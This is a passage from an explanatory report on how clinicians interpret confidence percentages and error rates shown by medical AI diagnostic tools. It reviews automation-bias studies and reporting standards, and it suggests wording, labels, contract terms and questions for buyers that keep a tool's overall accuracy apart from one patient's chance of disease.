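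Fregosi and colleagues call the fitting labels "calibrated", but a real calibrated tool is sometimes wrong when its confidence is high, so recalibrating a hospital's tool would probably improve results less than the gap between 2 and 20 points suggests. People can also come to notice inflated confidence. In an online image-sorting task, Capiola, Harris and colleagues (*Are you sure about that?*, 2025) found that people mostly trusted a model less when its confidence was high but its accuracy was low, though they also did worse and took longer.

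### Right advice and wrong advice

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, tested 259 primary care doctors and medical students in Sweden. The participants looked at 21 photographs of eardrums and classified each one as normal, as having fluid behind it, or as acutely infected. Immediately afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with a probability for each diagnosis presented as an AI tool's. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, and nobody told the participants. The highest probability was on the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and on a wrong one for three.

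| Participants | Tool right: accuracy alone | Tool right: with the tool | Tool wrong: accuracy alone | Tool wrong: with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 67% | 83% | 41% | 25% |
| Medical students | 69% | 83% | 35% | 17% |
| Doctors with 11 or more years' experience | 71% | 87% | 56% | 36% |

Participants' overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% because the tool was right far more often than it was wrong. But they followed bad advice about as readily as good advice. They abandoned 174 of the 322 correct answers that the tool contradicted (54%) and corrected 784 of the 1,530 wrong answers that it contradicted (51%).

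Some of this switching had nothing to do with the tool, since participants abandoned 9% of their right answers on the second viewing even when the tool agreed with them. The three photographs with wrong advice were also harder than the rest. Because everyone saw the percentages, the study can't show whether they had any effect beyond that of the suggested diagnosis.

Even badly wrong percentages can mislead junior doctors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases. Each description included an "AI estimated malignancy risk" percentage and a sentence interpreting it. In half of the readings, the percentage was deliberately wrong by 33 to 80 points.

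Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77% of cases when the percentage was sensible and in 45% when it was wrong. For cancers, the figure fell from 92% to 48%. Residents in their last two years did about equally well either way (91% and 89%). Experience helped less in the Swedish study, probably because the tool made its mistakes there on photographs that were hard for everyone. ChatGPT wrote the breast cases as text to fit a category, which may have made a wrong percentage easier for senior residents to spot.

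### When the tool says it is unsure

A low confidence figure is meant to make the clinician check a case more carefully. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) found that it may not have this effect on the people who need it most. Eight French pathologists graded 115 throat biopsies twice, once with an AI tool and once without, at least two weeks apart. The screen showed the tool's diagnosis, a confidence percentage and the word "high" or "low".

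With the tool, the pathologists detected 89% of invasive cancers, up from 83% without it. But in 19 readings they missed a cancer that the tool had also missed. These readings came from only six biopsies, and the tool's confidence was low on all six. On four of them, pathologists who missed the cancer with the tool had found it without the tool. The less experienced pathologists accepted the tool's diagnosis of normal tissue or a mild abnormality. Specialists made less serious errors on the same biopsies.

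Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues suggest a pop-up alert for low-confidence results, because a written guide and a video tutorial had not been enough. The tool's confidence percentage was also unusual because it measured the gap between the two highest probabilities. A tool that gave 55% to one diagnosis and 40% to the next would show a confidence of 15%, which a pathologist could easily take for a 15% chance that the diagnosis was right.

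In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), showing low confidence had the intended effect. The 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, judged breast ultrasound images with only the tool's diagnosis, and later with its probabilities for "healthy", "benign" and "malignant". When the highest probability was under 90%, they trusted and agreed with the tool slightly less, and took longer, than when they saw no probabilities.

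Rezaeian and colleagues also report that confidence of 90% or more made clinicians over-reliant and less accurate, but the evidence is thin. Accuracy dropped by 1.5 percentage points. They also report an 8.7-point drop at low confidence but treat it as statistically unreliable, which is odd because both results come from the same analysis of the same data. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the comparison.

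*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) found that the classifier's displayed certainty had almost no effect on clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. Their confidence averaged 7.82 when the classifier was shown as certain and 7.69 when it was shown as uncertain.

### Following a number and understanding it

All these experiments measure reliance, trust or accuracy, but participants were not asked what the number meant. A doctor might follow a "90%" because she thinks 90 of 100 such patients are ill, or because she thinks the tool gets 90% of its cases right, and she would behave the same way in either case.

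One of Rechkemmer and Yin's measures comes closest to testing understanding. After each prediction, participants rated the chance that the model was correct, from 0 to 1. Higher confidence scores raised this rating by an average of 7 percentage points, though the midpoints of the high and low confidence ranges were 25 points apart. Raising the model's stated accuracy from 60% to 90% increased the rating by nearly 3 points, even though the predictions and confidence scores stayed the same. Some participants may have confused the model's overall accuracy with its confidence in one prediction, or they may have sensibly given less weight to confidence scores from a less accurate model.

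Researchers could test directly whether clinicians confuse the two figures. They could show clinicians a result from the 1,000-patient example, such as "probability of disease: 50%", along with the tool's accuracy of 90%, and ask how many of 100 patients with this result have the disease and how many of the tool's 1,000 predictions were correct. The answers are 50 and 900. A clinician who answers 90 to the first question has mistaken the tool's overall accuracy for the probability of disease, and one who answers 500 to the second has made the reverse mistake.

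### Percentage, category or count

A calibrated percentage gives a doctor the most information. She can compare it with her own threshold for treating.

People don't always take a percentage at face value when they act on it. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) had online volunteers decide whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, or whether to approve a loan. Calibrating a neural network's outputs did not by itself bring people's decisions into line with the predictions, but further adjusting the outputs using prospect theory did. According to that theory, people treat very likely events as less likely than they are and very unlikely ones as more likely.

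On the curve that Nizri and colleagues used, people respond to 91% roughly as if it were 80%, so a screen would have to print 91% to convey a patient's 80% chance. A hospital should not do this, because the display would be deliberately miscalibrated, and anyone who copied the figure into the notes or combined it with another test would be using a wrong number. Decisions that follow the predictions more closely also aren't necessarily better.

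A percentage can also be hard to judge on its own. Sheng and colleagues cite a system whose designers worried that clinicians would not know whether a predicted probability was high without seeing other patients' predictions. A screen could add the patient's rank as a second percentage, but this could make a modest risk look like a large one. In the 1,000-patient example, a patient at 20% scores higher than 820 of the 1,000, so the screen would show "higher than 82% of patients" beside "20%". A small graph of all patients' predictions with this one marked would give the same information without a second percentage.

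Fregosi and colleagues chose categories such as "high" over percentages because people disagree about how much confidence a percentage represents. In earlier studies, 75% counted as high confidence in some and medium in others. In the experiments above, 85% counted as high for Rechkemmer and Yin and as low for Rezaeian and colleagues. But categories don't remove this problem, because a doctor who sees only "high" can't tell which cut-offs apply. A category also hides the difference between a flagged patient at 80% and one at 20%. If a hospital uses categories, it should print beside each one the share of patients in it who had the disease.

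A count restates the percentage as people, as in "of 100 patients with this reading, about 50 had the disease." This is clearer because a count has to name the group. "50%" might be the chance of disease, the tool's confidence in its label or its accuracy, while "50 of 100 patients with this reading" can only be the chance of disease. Trials have found that natural frequencies help people work out a PPV from a sensitivity and a prevalence, but a calibrated display already gives the result, so those trials don't show that a count is easier to read than a percentage. A count also takes more space, which matters on a crowded screen.

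### Withholding doubtful results

Some designers prefer to hide a result when the tool is unsure and leave the decision to the clinician. The usual assumption is that clinicians will then decide as they would have without a tool. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

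Each clinician decided how to treat nine real patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The first three cases had no AI. For the next six, some clinicians saw the AI's score for every condition. Other clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong scores.

On the conditions that the AI got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong scores. Withholding those scores reversed part of this drop. But clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld a score left more patients who needed treatment untreated than clinicians working without AI did, especially if they had never used AI at work. This happened although they had all ticked a box confirming that a missing score did not indicate whether the patient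 had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

The experiment also tested withholding under easier conditions than a hospital would offer. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they hid every wrong score and few correct ones. In practice, withholding would have to depend on the tool's confidence, which can be high when it is wrong. Tang and Chen cite two more problems from work published in 2026. Models seldom withhold predictions in the cases where doing so matters clinically, and if a tool is less well calibrated for rarer conditions, withholding can harm patients with those conditions even when the tool's average calibration error is small.

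Radiologists also seem to take the lack of an AI flag as a sign that there is no cancer. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a British study of 60 mammograms, including 14 on which the AI had missed a cancer. On those 14, radiologists' sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking suggested that radiologists using the AI searched the images slightly less. But on images that the AI had wrongly flagged, specificity was higher with the AI (39%) than without it (21%).

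Withholding results also makes a tool's advertised figures look better. If the example tool hid every result of 20% or 50%, its accuracy on the remaining 880 patients would be 97.5%, up from 90%. But the 120 patients without a result would include 42 of the 100 who are ill, and someone would still have to diagnose them.

### Error rates for each score

Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, argue that a radiologist can't interpret an AI score without more context. They give six reasons:

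- Scales differ between tools. One mammography program scores from 1 to 10, and another uses percentages.
- A software update can change what a tool's scores mean.
- Two radiologists can act differently on the same score, one recommending a biopsy at 2 and the other at 3.
- A radiologist's own sense of what a score means changes with experience.
- Radiologists don't know how the scores are spread among patients, and the spread at their hospital may differ from the one in the developer's data.
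- Colours can mislead. Red does not mean danger in every culture, and 8% of men of European descent have red-green colour blindness.

One remedy is to run the tool on the hospital's past cases and print two rates beside each score. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of patients with that score or higher who don't have the disease. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of patients with lower scores who do have it. In one example, a breast cancer score of 0.2 has an FDR of 98% and an FOR of 0.24%.

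A related paper, *A universal translator for AI scores* (2025), applies the method to 130,712 screening mammograms, 907 of them with cancer. With the threshold at the lowest scores, the FDR was 99.27% and the FOR was 0.03%. With it at the highest scores, they were 60.98% and 0.65%. That second FOR is close to the prevalence of 0.69%, so a mammogram that scored below the highest threshold was almost as likely to show cancer as one picked at random. When a disease is rare, the FOR is low even if the tool performs poorly, so a display that shows the FOR should also show the prevalence.

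### What the rates mean for one patient

The 1,000-patient example shows a bigger problem:

| Displayed probability | Chance that this patient does not have the disease | FDR, this reading or higher | FOR, lower readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% (12 of 60) | 5.5% (52 of 940) |
| 50% | 50% | 35% (42 of 120) | 2.5% (22 of 880) |
| 20% | 80% | 50% (90 of 180) | 1.2% (10 of 820) |

If a patient has a reading of 50%, the flag has a 50% chance of being a false alarm, because 30 of the 60 patients with that reading are well. The FDR for "50% or higher" is only 35%, because it also counts the 60 patients at 80%, most of whom are ill. Similarly, the FDR for "20% or higher" is 50%, but a patient at 20% has an 80% chance of being well. As long as higher scores go with higher risk, the FDR understates the chance of a false alarm for every patient except those with the top score.

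The FOR is even easier to misread. A radiologist considering dismissing the patient at 50% may see "FOR 2.5%" and take it for the risk of doing so. But the 2.5% describes people with lower readings, and this patient's risk of having the disease is 50%. Both rates describe groups, and printing them beside one patient's score can again lead clinicians to mistake a group's rate for that patient's risk.

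The proposal still has a good case. The rates apply to tools with any scoring scale, so radiologists who use several programs would have one way to compare them. They also let a clinician weigh false alarms against missed cases, as a hospital needs to do when it chooses a threshold. Bernstein and colleagues want hospitals to calculate the rates from local records, because a manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity may not hold locally even after an adjustment for prevalence. A rate for a threshold is also more precise than a rate for one score, because it covers more patients. In the example, the share of patients scored exactly 50% who are ill could plausibly be from 37% to 63%, while the FDR for "50% or higher" could be from 27% to 44%.

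An alternative is to show the share of patients in each score band who have the disease, as DermaSensor's maker does for three groups of scores. Each figure counts only patients in that band, so it describes patients with scores similar to the current patient's. The bands have to be wide enough to include a few dozen patients with the disease and narrow enough that the patients in each have similar risks. Band rates would then go on the screen the clinician sees for each patient, and threshold rates in the document that explains why the hospital chose its threshold. A tool that gives well-calibrated probabilities doesn't need to show either rate on that screen.

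Bernstein and colleagues predicted that their rates would help radiologists agree with one another and raise fewer false alarms. In 2025 they proposed a test in which radiologists would read the same images twice, about a month apart, once with the score alone and once with the rates as well. That would show whether adding the rates helps, but the researchers would have to test other displays to find out whether the rates are better than a calibrated probability or band rates.

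### Error rates in front of a jury

Bernstein and other researchers at Brown University have also studied how error rates affect legal judgments. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results. Two groups of mock jurors, of 652 and 682 people, read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a cancer. The table shows the share who sided against the radiologist.

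| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and its FOR is 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and its FDR is 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harder on a radiologist who had missed something that the AI found. Telling jurors that half of the AI's flags are false alarms reduced the share siding against the radiologist by 24 percentage points in the brain-bleed case, but by only 6 in the cancer case.

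The jurors may have reacted to learning that the AI makes mistakes at all, not to the size of the error rate. Bernstein offers this explanation in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. He thinks people tend to assume AI is perfect, and sympathize more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it isn't. The study used only one value for each error rate, so the results can't show whether an FDR of 10% would have had a different effect from 50%.

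An overall FDR can also mislead a jury about one scan. If 95% of patients with this patient's score have a bleed, hearing that half of the AI's flags are false would make the radiologist's decision to ignore the flag look far more reasonable than it was. If the score barely crossed the threshold, the same figure would make that decision look less reasonable than it was. To judge the decision, the jury needs to know what share of patients with that score had a bleed, and the radiologist needed the same information at the time.

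The definition also needs the right denominator. Brown University's article describes the FOR as a proportion of the AI's results, but it is a proportion of the negative results only. The same mistake would change the example tool's FDR from 50% (90 of 180 flags) to 9% (90 of 1,000 patients).

### Wording that keeps the two figures apart

The result screen should show the tool's confidence in its prediction for that patient, with the tool's overall accuracy on a separate page that clinicians can open when deciding whether to use the tool. The wordings below follow that rule. Most of the numbers come from the 1,000-patient example, and researchers have not yet tested any of the wordings on clinicians.

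| Situation | Suggested wording | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probability | "Probability of disease: 50%. Of 100 patients here with this reading, about 50 had the disease." | "Disease, 50% (accuracy 90%)" |
| Tool that chooses a label | "Most likely: no disease. Probability of disease: 20%." | "No disease, 80%" |
| Suspicion score | "Score 4 out of 5. Of 100 patients here who scored 4, about 30 had the disease." | "Score 4 out of 5, FDR 50%" |
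| Flag only | "Flagged. Of 100 patients flagged here, about 50 had the disease." | "Flagged (sensitivity 90%)" |
| Result withheld | "No result for heart failure. The patient may or may not have it." | A blank space |
| Page about the tool | "We tested the tool on 1,000 patients. It flagged 90 of the 100 who had the disease and 90 of the 900 who did not. These figures do not give any one patient's chance of disease." | "90% accurate" |
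| Talking to the patient | "About half of the people with your result turn out to have the disease, so we need another test." | "The computer is 90% accurate, and it thinks you have it." |
| Medical notes | "Version 2.1 showed a 50% probability of disease and flagged the patient (threshold 10%)." | "AI positive, 90%" |

The word "here" implies that the hospital has checked the figure on its own patients. If the figure comes from the developer's study, the screen should read, for example, "of 100 patients in the developer's study". The suggested wording for a withheld result is more explicit than the message Jabbour and colleagues used, but clinicians in their study undertreated patients even after ticking a box that explained the message, so better wording may not be enough. A hospital that withholds results should compare treatment rates for those patients before and after it installs the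 tool.

Before a new display goes live, the hospital can also show it to a dozen clinicians and ask them how many of 100 patients with this reading have the disease, and how many of the tool's predictions are correct. If several give the same answer to both questions, the display needs to be revised.

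## Reporting performance so that the two figures stay apart

A result screen has room for little more than one number about one patient. The other information that clinicians and buyers need goes into the report of the study that tested the tool, the label (the instructions and other material the manufacturer supplies) and the hospital's purchase contract. All three usually give a figure for a group of patients, such as "90% accurate", but they also need to explain the number on the screen and give the evidence for it.

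### Eight things to state

1. What the displayed number means, in one sentence, such as "The percentage is the estimated chance that this patient has the disease."
2. Who the tested patients were, how they came to be tested, and what share had the disease.
3. The decision threshold and the software version.
4. Sensitivity and specificity, with 95% confidence intervals and the four counts behind them.
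5. PPV and NPV at the prevalence in the study, and at two or three others that buyers are likely to have.
6. A calibration plot for the probability of disease, from patients whose records the developers did not use to build the tool.
7. The share of patients in each score band who had the disease, and the number of patients in the band.
8. The same results for groups that matter, such as men and women, or different makes of scanner.

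A calibration plot isn't possible for a tool that shows a suspicion score, so performance reports have to use score bands instead. Neither is necessary if the tool only flags patients.

PPV needs to be reported at more than one prevalence because the study's own prevalence is often artificial. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, write that in studies submitted for regulatory approval, about half the patients commonly have the disease, mainly to keep the studies small. Their example is an approved tool that looks for unsuspected blood clots in the lungs, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If half the patients had clots, 95% of the patients it flagged would have them. In a hospital where 3% of patients have clots, 37% of those flagged would have them, though the tool's accuracy would still be 95%.

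### What each document adds

A study report has to account for every patient, including those for whom the tool gave no result. In its 2025 draft guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, FDA describes two imaginary phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease. One app looks more accurate because it rejects more photographs as "low quality", and some of those are really difficult cases. FDA suggests recalculating the results as if the tool had got every rejected case wrong. An app that is right on 810 of 900 photographs and rejects another 100 would then score 81% instead of 90%.

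A label has to be short enough to read, so the definition of the displayed number should come first. If a hospital can change the threshold, FDA's draft recommends that the label explain how users can tell which threshold is in use. The draft also encourages manufacturers to test whether users can find and apply the information. In that test, a manufacturer could use the two questions a hospital would ask before it starts using a new display.

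Kelly proposes a contract in which developers make explicit promises about calibration, performance in subgroups and behaviour on unfamiliar patients. Each promise comes with evidence and a condition that counts as a breach, and the responses to a breach range from recalibrating the tool to suspending it. Kelly describes the contract as a professional agreement that does not define liability, so a hospital's lawyers would still have to write enforceable terms.

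Kelly's example of a breach is a statistically significant rise in calibration error since installation. That test depends on the size of the hospital. A large one could detect a trivial change, and a small one could miss a serious change for years. A limit on the size of the error works better, for example:

"The seller will recalibrate the tool without charge if, over any period with at least 200 confirmed cases, the displayed probabilities add up to at least 25% more or fewer cases than occurred."

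With 200 cases, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 14%. The hospital should apply the limit to flagged patients separately as well, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total. The contract also needs to cover:

- a trial on the hospital's own patients before payment
- access to a log of every prediction
- notice of each software update, with new calibration results
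- the right to publish what the hospital finds
- the right to suspend the tool.

Klontzas and colleagues write that buyers can't always adjust the threshold on tools approved for sale in Europe, so they should ask the seller about it before buying.

### What the reporting standards cover

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, published a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model, including models for diagnosis. These items bear on the displayed number:

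- Under 12e, authors specify the measures and plots they used to evaluate the model. Calibration is one of the examples.
- Under 12f and 24, they describe any recalibration and report how the updated model performed.
- Under 13, authors who adjusted for uneven numbers of ill and well patients explain why and how, and describe any recalibration afterwards.
- Under 15, they state whether the model produces probabilities or classifications, and how they chose any threshold.
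- Under 23a, they report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups.

The glossary of the TRIPOD+AI statement (Collins et al.) recommends a calibration plot with a smoothed curve, but the statement doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. Item 12e asks studies to specify the performance measures they used, so a study that measured only the AUC could satisfy it by naming the AUC. Item 15 asks studies to specify the model's output, but it applies only to studies that develop a model. A hospital testing a tool it has bought could therefore follow the checklist without explaining what the tool's confidence score means.

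STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of how accurately an AI tool diagnoses a disease. Sounderajah and colleagues published it in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* lists what authors should report, including the cut-off and the reason for it (15c), whether the data match the patients the tool is meant for (28), a table of the tool's results against the true diagnoses (30), and accuracy with its precision (31).

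None of the 40 items mentions calibration. Item 1 calls for at least one measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, so a group figure is among the first things a reader sees. Item 30 is useful because it lets authors report the distribution of the tool's results instead of a count of flags. If they list the scores of ill and well patients separately, a reader can work out what share of patients at each score were ill.

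*Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* recommends STARD-AI for studies of detecting disease on dental images and TRIPOD+AI for studies of prediction models. A diagnostic tool that displays a probability falls under both checklists, but researchers who treat it purely as a detector can follow the recommended checklist, STARD-AI, and never mention calibration.

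Klontzas and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advise radiologists to test tools on local data, report PPV and NPV alongside sensitivity and specificity, and check subgroups. They caution against uncalibrated probabilities but don't include calibration in their key recommendations. They give the Brier score as an example of a calibration measure, although it doesn't measure calibration alone.

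One approach for uncommon diseases is to report the F1 score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, instead of accuracy. The blood-clot tool's F1 score at 3% prevalence is 53%. This shows the tool's weakness more clearly than "95% accurate" does, but it gives clinicians another percentage that isn't an individual patient's chance of disease.

### How often studies report calibration

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) examined 71 studies. Of these, 64 reported an AUC and 56 (79%) did not address calibration. The review predates both checklists, so it can't show whether they have helped. For tools already in use, the closest evidence is Gray and colleagues' review of 130 tools, which found that developers mostly tested ranking and classification.

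*Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found that many of the studies it reviewed did not report enough figures to rebuild the table of right and wrong results. Without those counts, readers cannot work out a PPV. *TRIAGE* (2026) lists the choice of threshold, subgroup analysis and uncertainty among the details that papers on diagnostic AI frequently omit.

### What the rules require

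FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in October 2026. According to FDA, it was on the agency's lower-priority list for fiscal 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version will contain recommendations that do not bind manufacturers.

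The draft recommends that a label explain what the output means and how to use it. It also recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals, for subgroups and for each threshold, and gives positive and negative predictive value (PPV and NPV) as examples of suitable measures. It discusses calibration in the parts about what manufacturers send to FDA, which call for an explanation of any calibration of the model's output and suggest a calibration plot as one way to test a risk score. The list of label contents and the example model card (a one- or two-page summary of a tool) both omit calibration, so an FDA reviewer might see a calibration plot that the doctor never sees.

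Two phrases in the draft could mislead readers looking for this information. "Calibration" sometimes means adjusting the device itself, as with a weighing scale. The draft also recommends that a manufacturer's public summary describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions". A manufacturer could meet this recommendation by reporting either the tool's confidence in each patient's result or a confidence interval around its sensitivity, two kinds of figure that readers already confuse.

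US law exempts decision support software for health professionals from FDA review if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. The exemption doesn't require anyone to have checked the probabilities the software displays.

A separate US rule, in the version published in January 2024, requires developers of certified electronic health record systems to let users see "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These include a description of the value the tool produces and measures of its validity and fairness, but the rule does not specify a calibration plot. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements, so a hospital should check whether they still apply before relying on them in a contract.

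The EU AI Act classifies many medical devices as high-risk systems. As Kelly summarizes it, Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics, and Article 13 requires them to give users the information they need to interpret the output. The rules for AI in medical devices were originally due to start in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest, so buyers should check the current text of the Act for the date.

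| Rule | Overall performance | Calibration | Meaning of the displayed figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Recommended on the label | Suggested for some tools in the submission to FDA; not listed for the label | Recommended on the label |
| US exemption for decision support | Not a condition | Not a condition | The professional must be able to review the basis for the recommendation |
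| US health record certification, 2024 version | Required | Not specified | Required, as a description of the output |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Required | Not specified | Required, as information for interpreting the output |

These rules don't cover chatbots well. In August 2026, FDA issued a discussion paper to gather comments on devices that use generative AI (announced in FDA, 2026), but it sets no requirements.

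### Whether regulators should require more

The main argument for a calibration requirement is that clinicians can't detect miscalibration themselves. A tool can show 99% confidence for a group of patients of whom only 80% are ill, yet flag the same patients it would if its confidence were accurate, and no one doctor sees enough of these patients to notice. AHRQ describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing AI output, often with little insight into how the tool reached it. Lin and colleagues point out that underconfident tools also do harm, because clinicians waste time double-checking them. Klontzas and colleagues object that the present "buyer beware" approach leaves radiologists to work out a tool's real performance without adequate guidance.

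Opponents can point to cost, delay and the length of reporting checklists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* names STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its adoption.

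The statistical objection is harder to answer. A precise calibration plot requires data from hundreds of patients with the disease, and the maker of a tool for a rare condition may never find that many. A plot from one group of hospitals may also not be accurate for another. Requiring these plots could also lead manufacturers to remove the percentage and show only a flag, which would give doctors less information.

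More information doesn't always improve understanding. The FDA's draft mentions research in which information about a device more than doubled people's willingness to use it. But willingness to use a tool is a poor measure of its label, because a good label should lead some buyers to decide against the tool.

A narrow rule would avoid most of these objections. Any tool that displays a percentage for one patient would have to define that percentage in one sentence and include a table showing how many patients at each level had the disease, with an uncertainty interval for each level. The table needs only a few rows, and manufacturers who have tested their tools on patients with confirmed diagnoses already have the data. Wide intervals would show readers when the study was too small. The rule would not show whether the figures hold at a new hospital, so local testing would still be necessary.

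### A model label and a flawed one

The labels below describe the invented tool that flagged 180 of 1,000 patients. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Part of the label | Model label | Flawed label | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number on the screen | "The percentage is the estimated chance that this patient has the disease. It is not the tool's accuracy." | "AI confidence" | Could mean the chance of disease or the chance that the tool's answer is right |
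| Tested group | "1,000 patients at one hospital, whose records we did not use to build the tool. 100 (10%) had the disease." | "Validated on 1,000 patients" | Leaves out the prevalence and the setting |
| Version and threshold | "Version 2.1 flags patients at 10% or more." | "Optimized threshold" | A hospital can't tell whether its own setting matches |
| Sensitivity and specificity | "Flagged 90 of 100 patients with the disease (83–94%). Did not flag 810 of 900 without it (88–92%)." | "90% accurate" | A tool that flagged nobody would score the same |
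| Flagged patients | "Of 100 flagged patients, about 8 have the disease where prevalence is 1%, 50 where it is 10% and 86 where it is 40%." | "PPV 90%" | True only where half of all patients are ill |
| Unflagged patients | "Of 1,000 unflagged patients, about 1, 12 and 69 have the disease at the same three prevalences." | "NPV 99%" | Gives no prevalence; the figure is 93% where 40% are ill |
| Calibration | "Shown 80%: 48 of 60 had the disease (68–88%). Shown 50%: 30 of 60 (37–63%). Shown 20%: 12 of 60 (12–32%). Shown about 1.2%: 10 of 820 (0.7–2.2%). Plot attached." | "AUC 0.92, so you can rely on the probabilities" | The AUC measures only ranking |
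| Subgroups | "Of patients shown 80%, 28 of 30 men and 20 of 30 women had the disease. The figure is probably too low for men and too high for women." | "Equal sensitivity in men and women" | Equal sensitivity can hide a reading that means different things for each |
| Patients without a result | "None." | "Low-quality images excluded" | Doesn't give the number, which may include the hardest cases |

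Although every number in the flawed label is correct, a doctor who read "90% accurate" and "PPV 90%" would conclude that a flagged patient has a 90% chance of the disease, when the chance in the tested group was 50%.

The model label's figures for 1% and 40% prevalence are valid only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same at those prevalences, and all the label's data come from one hospital.

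### Questions for a seller

| Question | Answer that should stop the purchase |
|---|---|
| What does the number beside a patient's result mean? | "How accurate the AI is", or different answers from the sales staff and the instructions |
| Of 100 patients with this reading, how many had the disease? | A sensitivity, an accuracy or an AUC in place of a count |
| What share of the tested patients had the disease, and what would the PPV be at our prevalence? | The seller doesn't know the share, or won't provide the sensitivity and specificity |
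| Did the study use the version and threshold that we would get? | No, and nobody has retested the tool since |
| How many patients got no result? | Nobody counted them |
| Can we run the tool silently on our own patients first, and keep the log? | No, or only if the hospital keeps the findings secret |
| What happens when you update the software? | Updates arrive without notice, or the hospital can't suspend the tool |

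A hospital can buy a tool that has no calibration study if its flags are useful and the seller can hide the confidence percentage. The hospital can then turn on the percentage after testing it locally. If the seller can't hide it, doctors will see an unchecked number for every patient, so the hospital should wait for calibration evidence.
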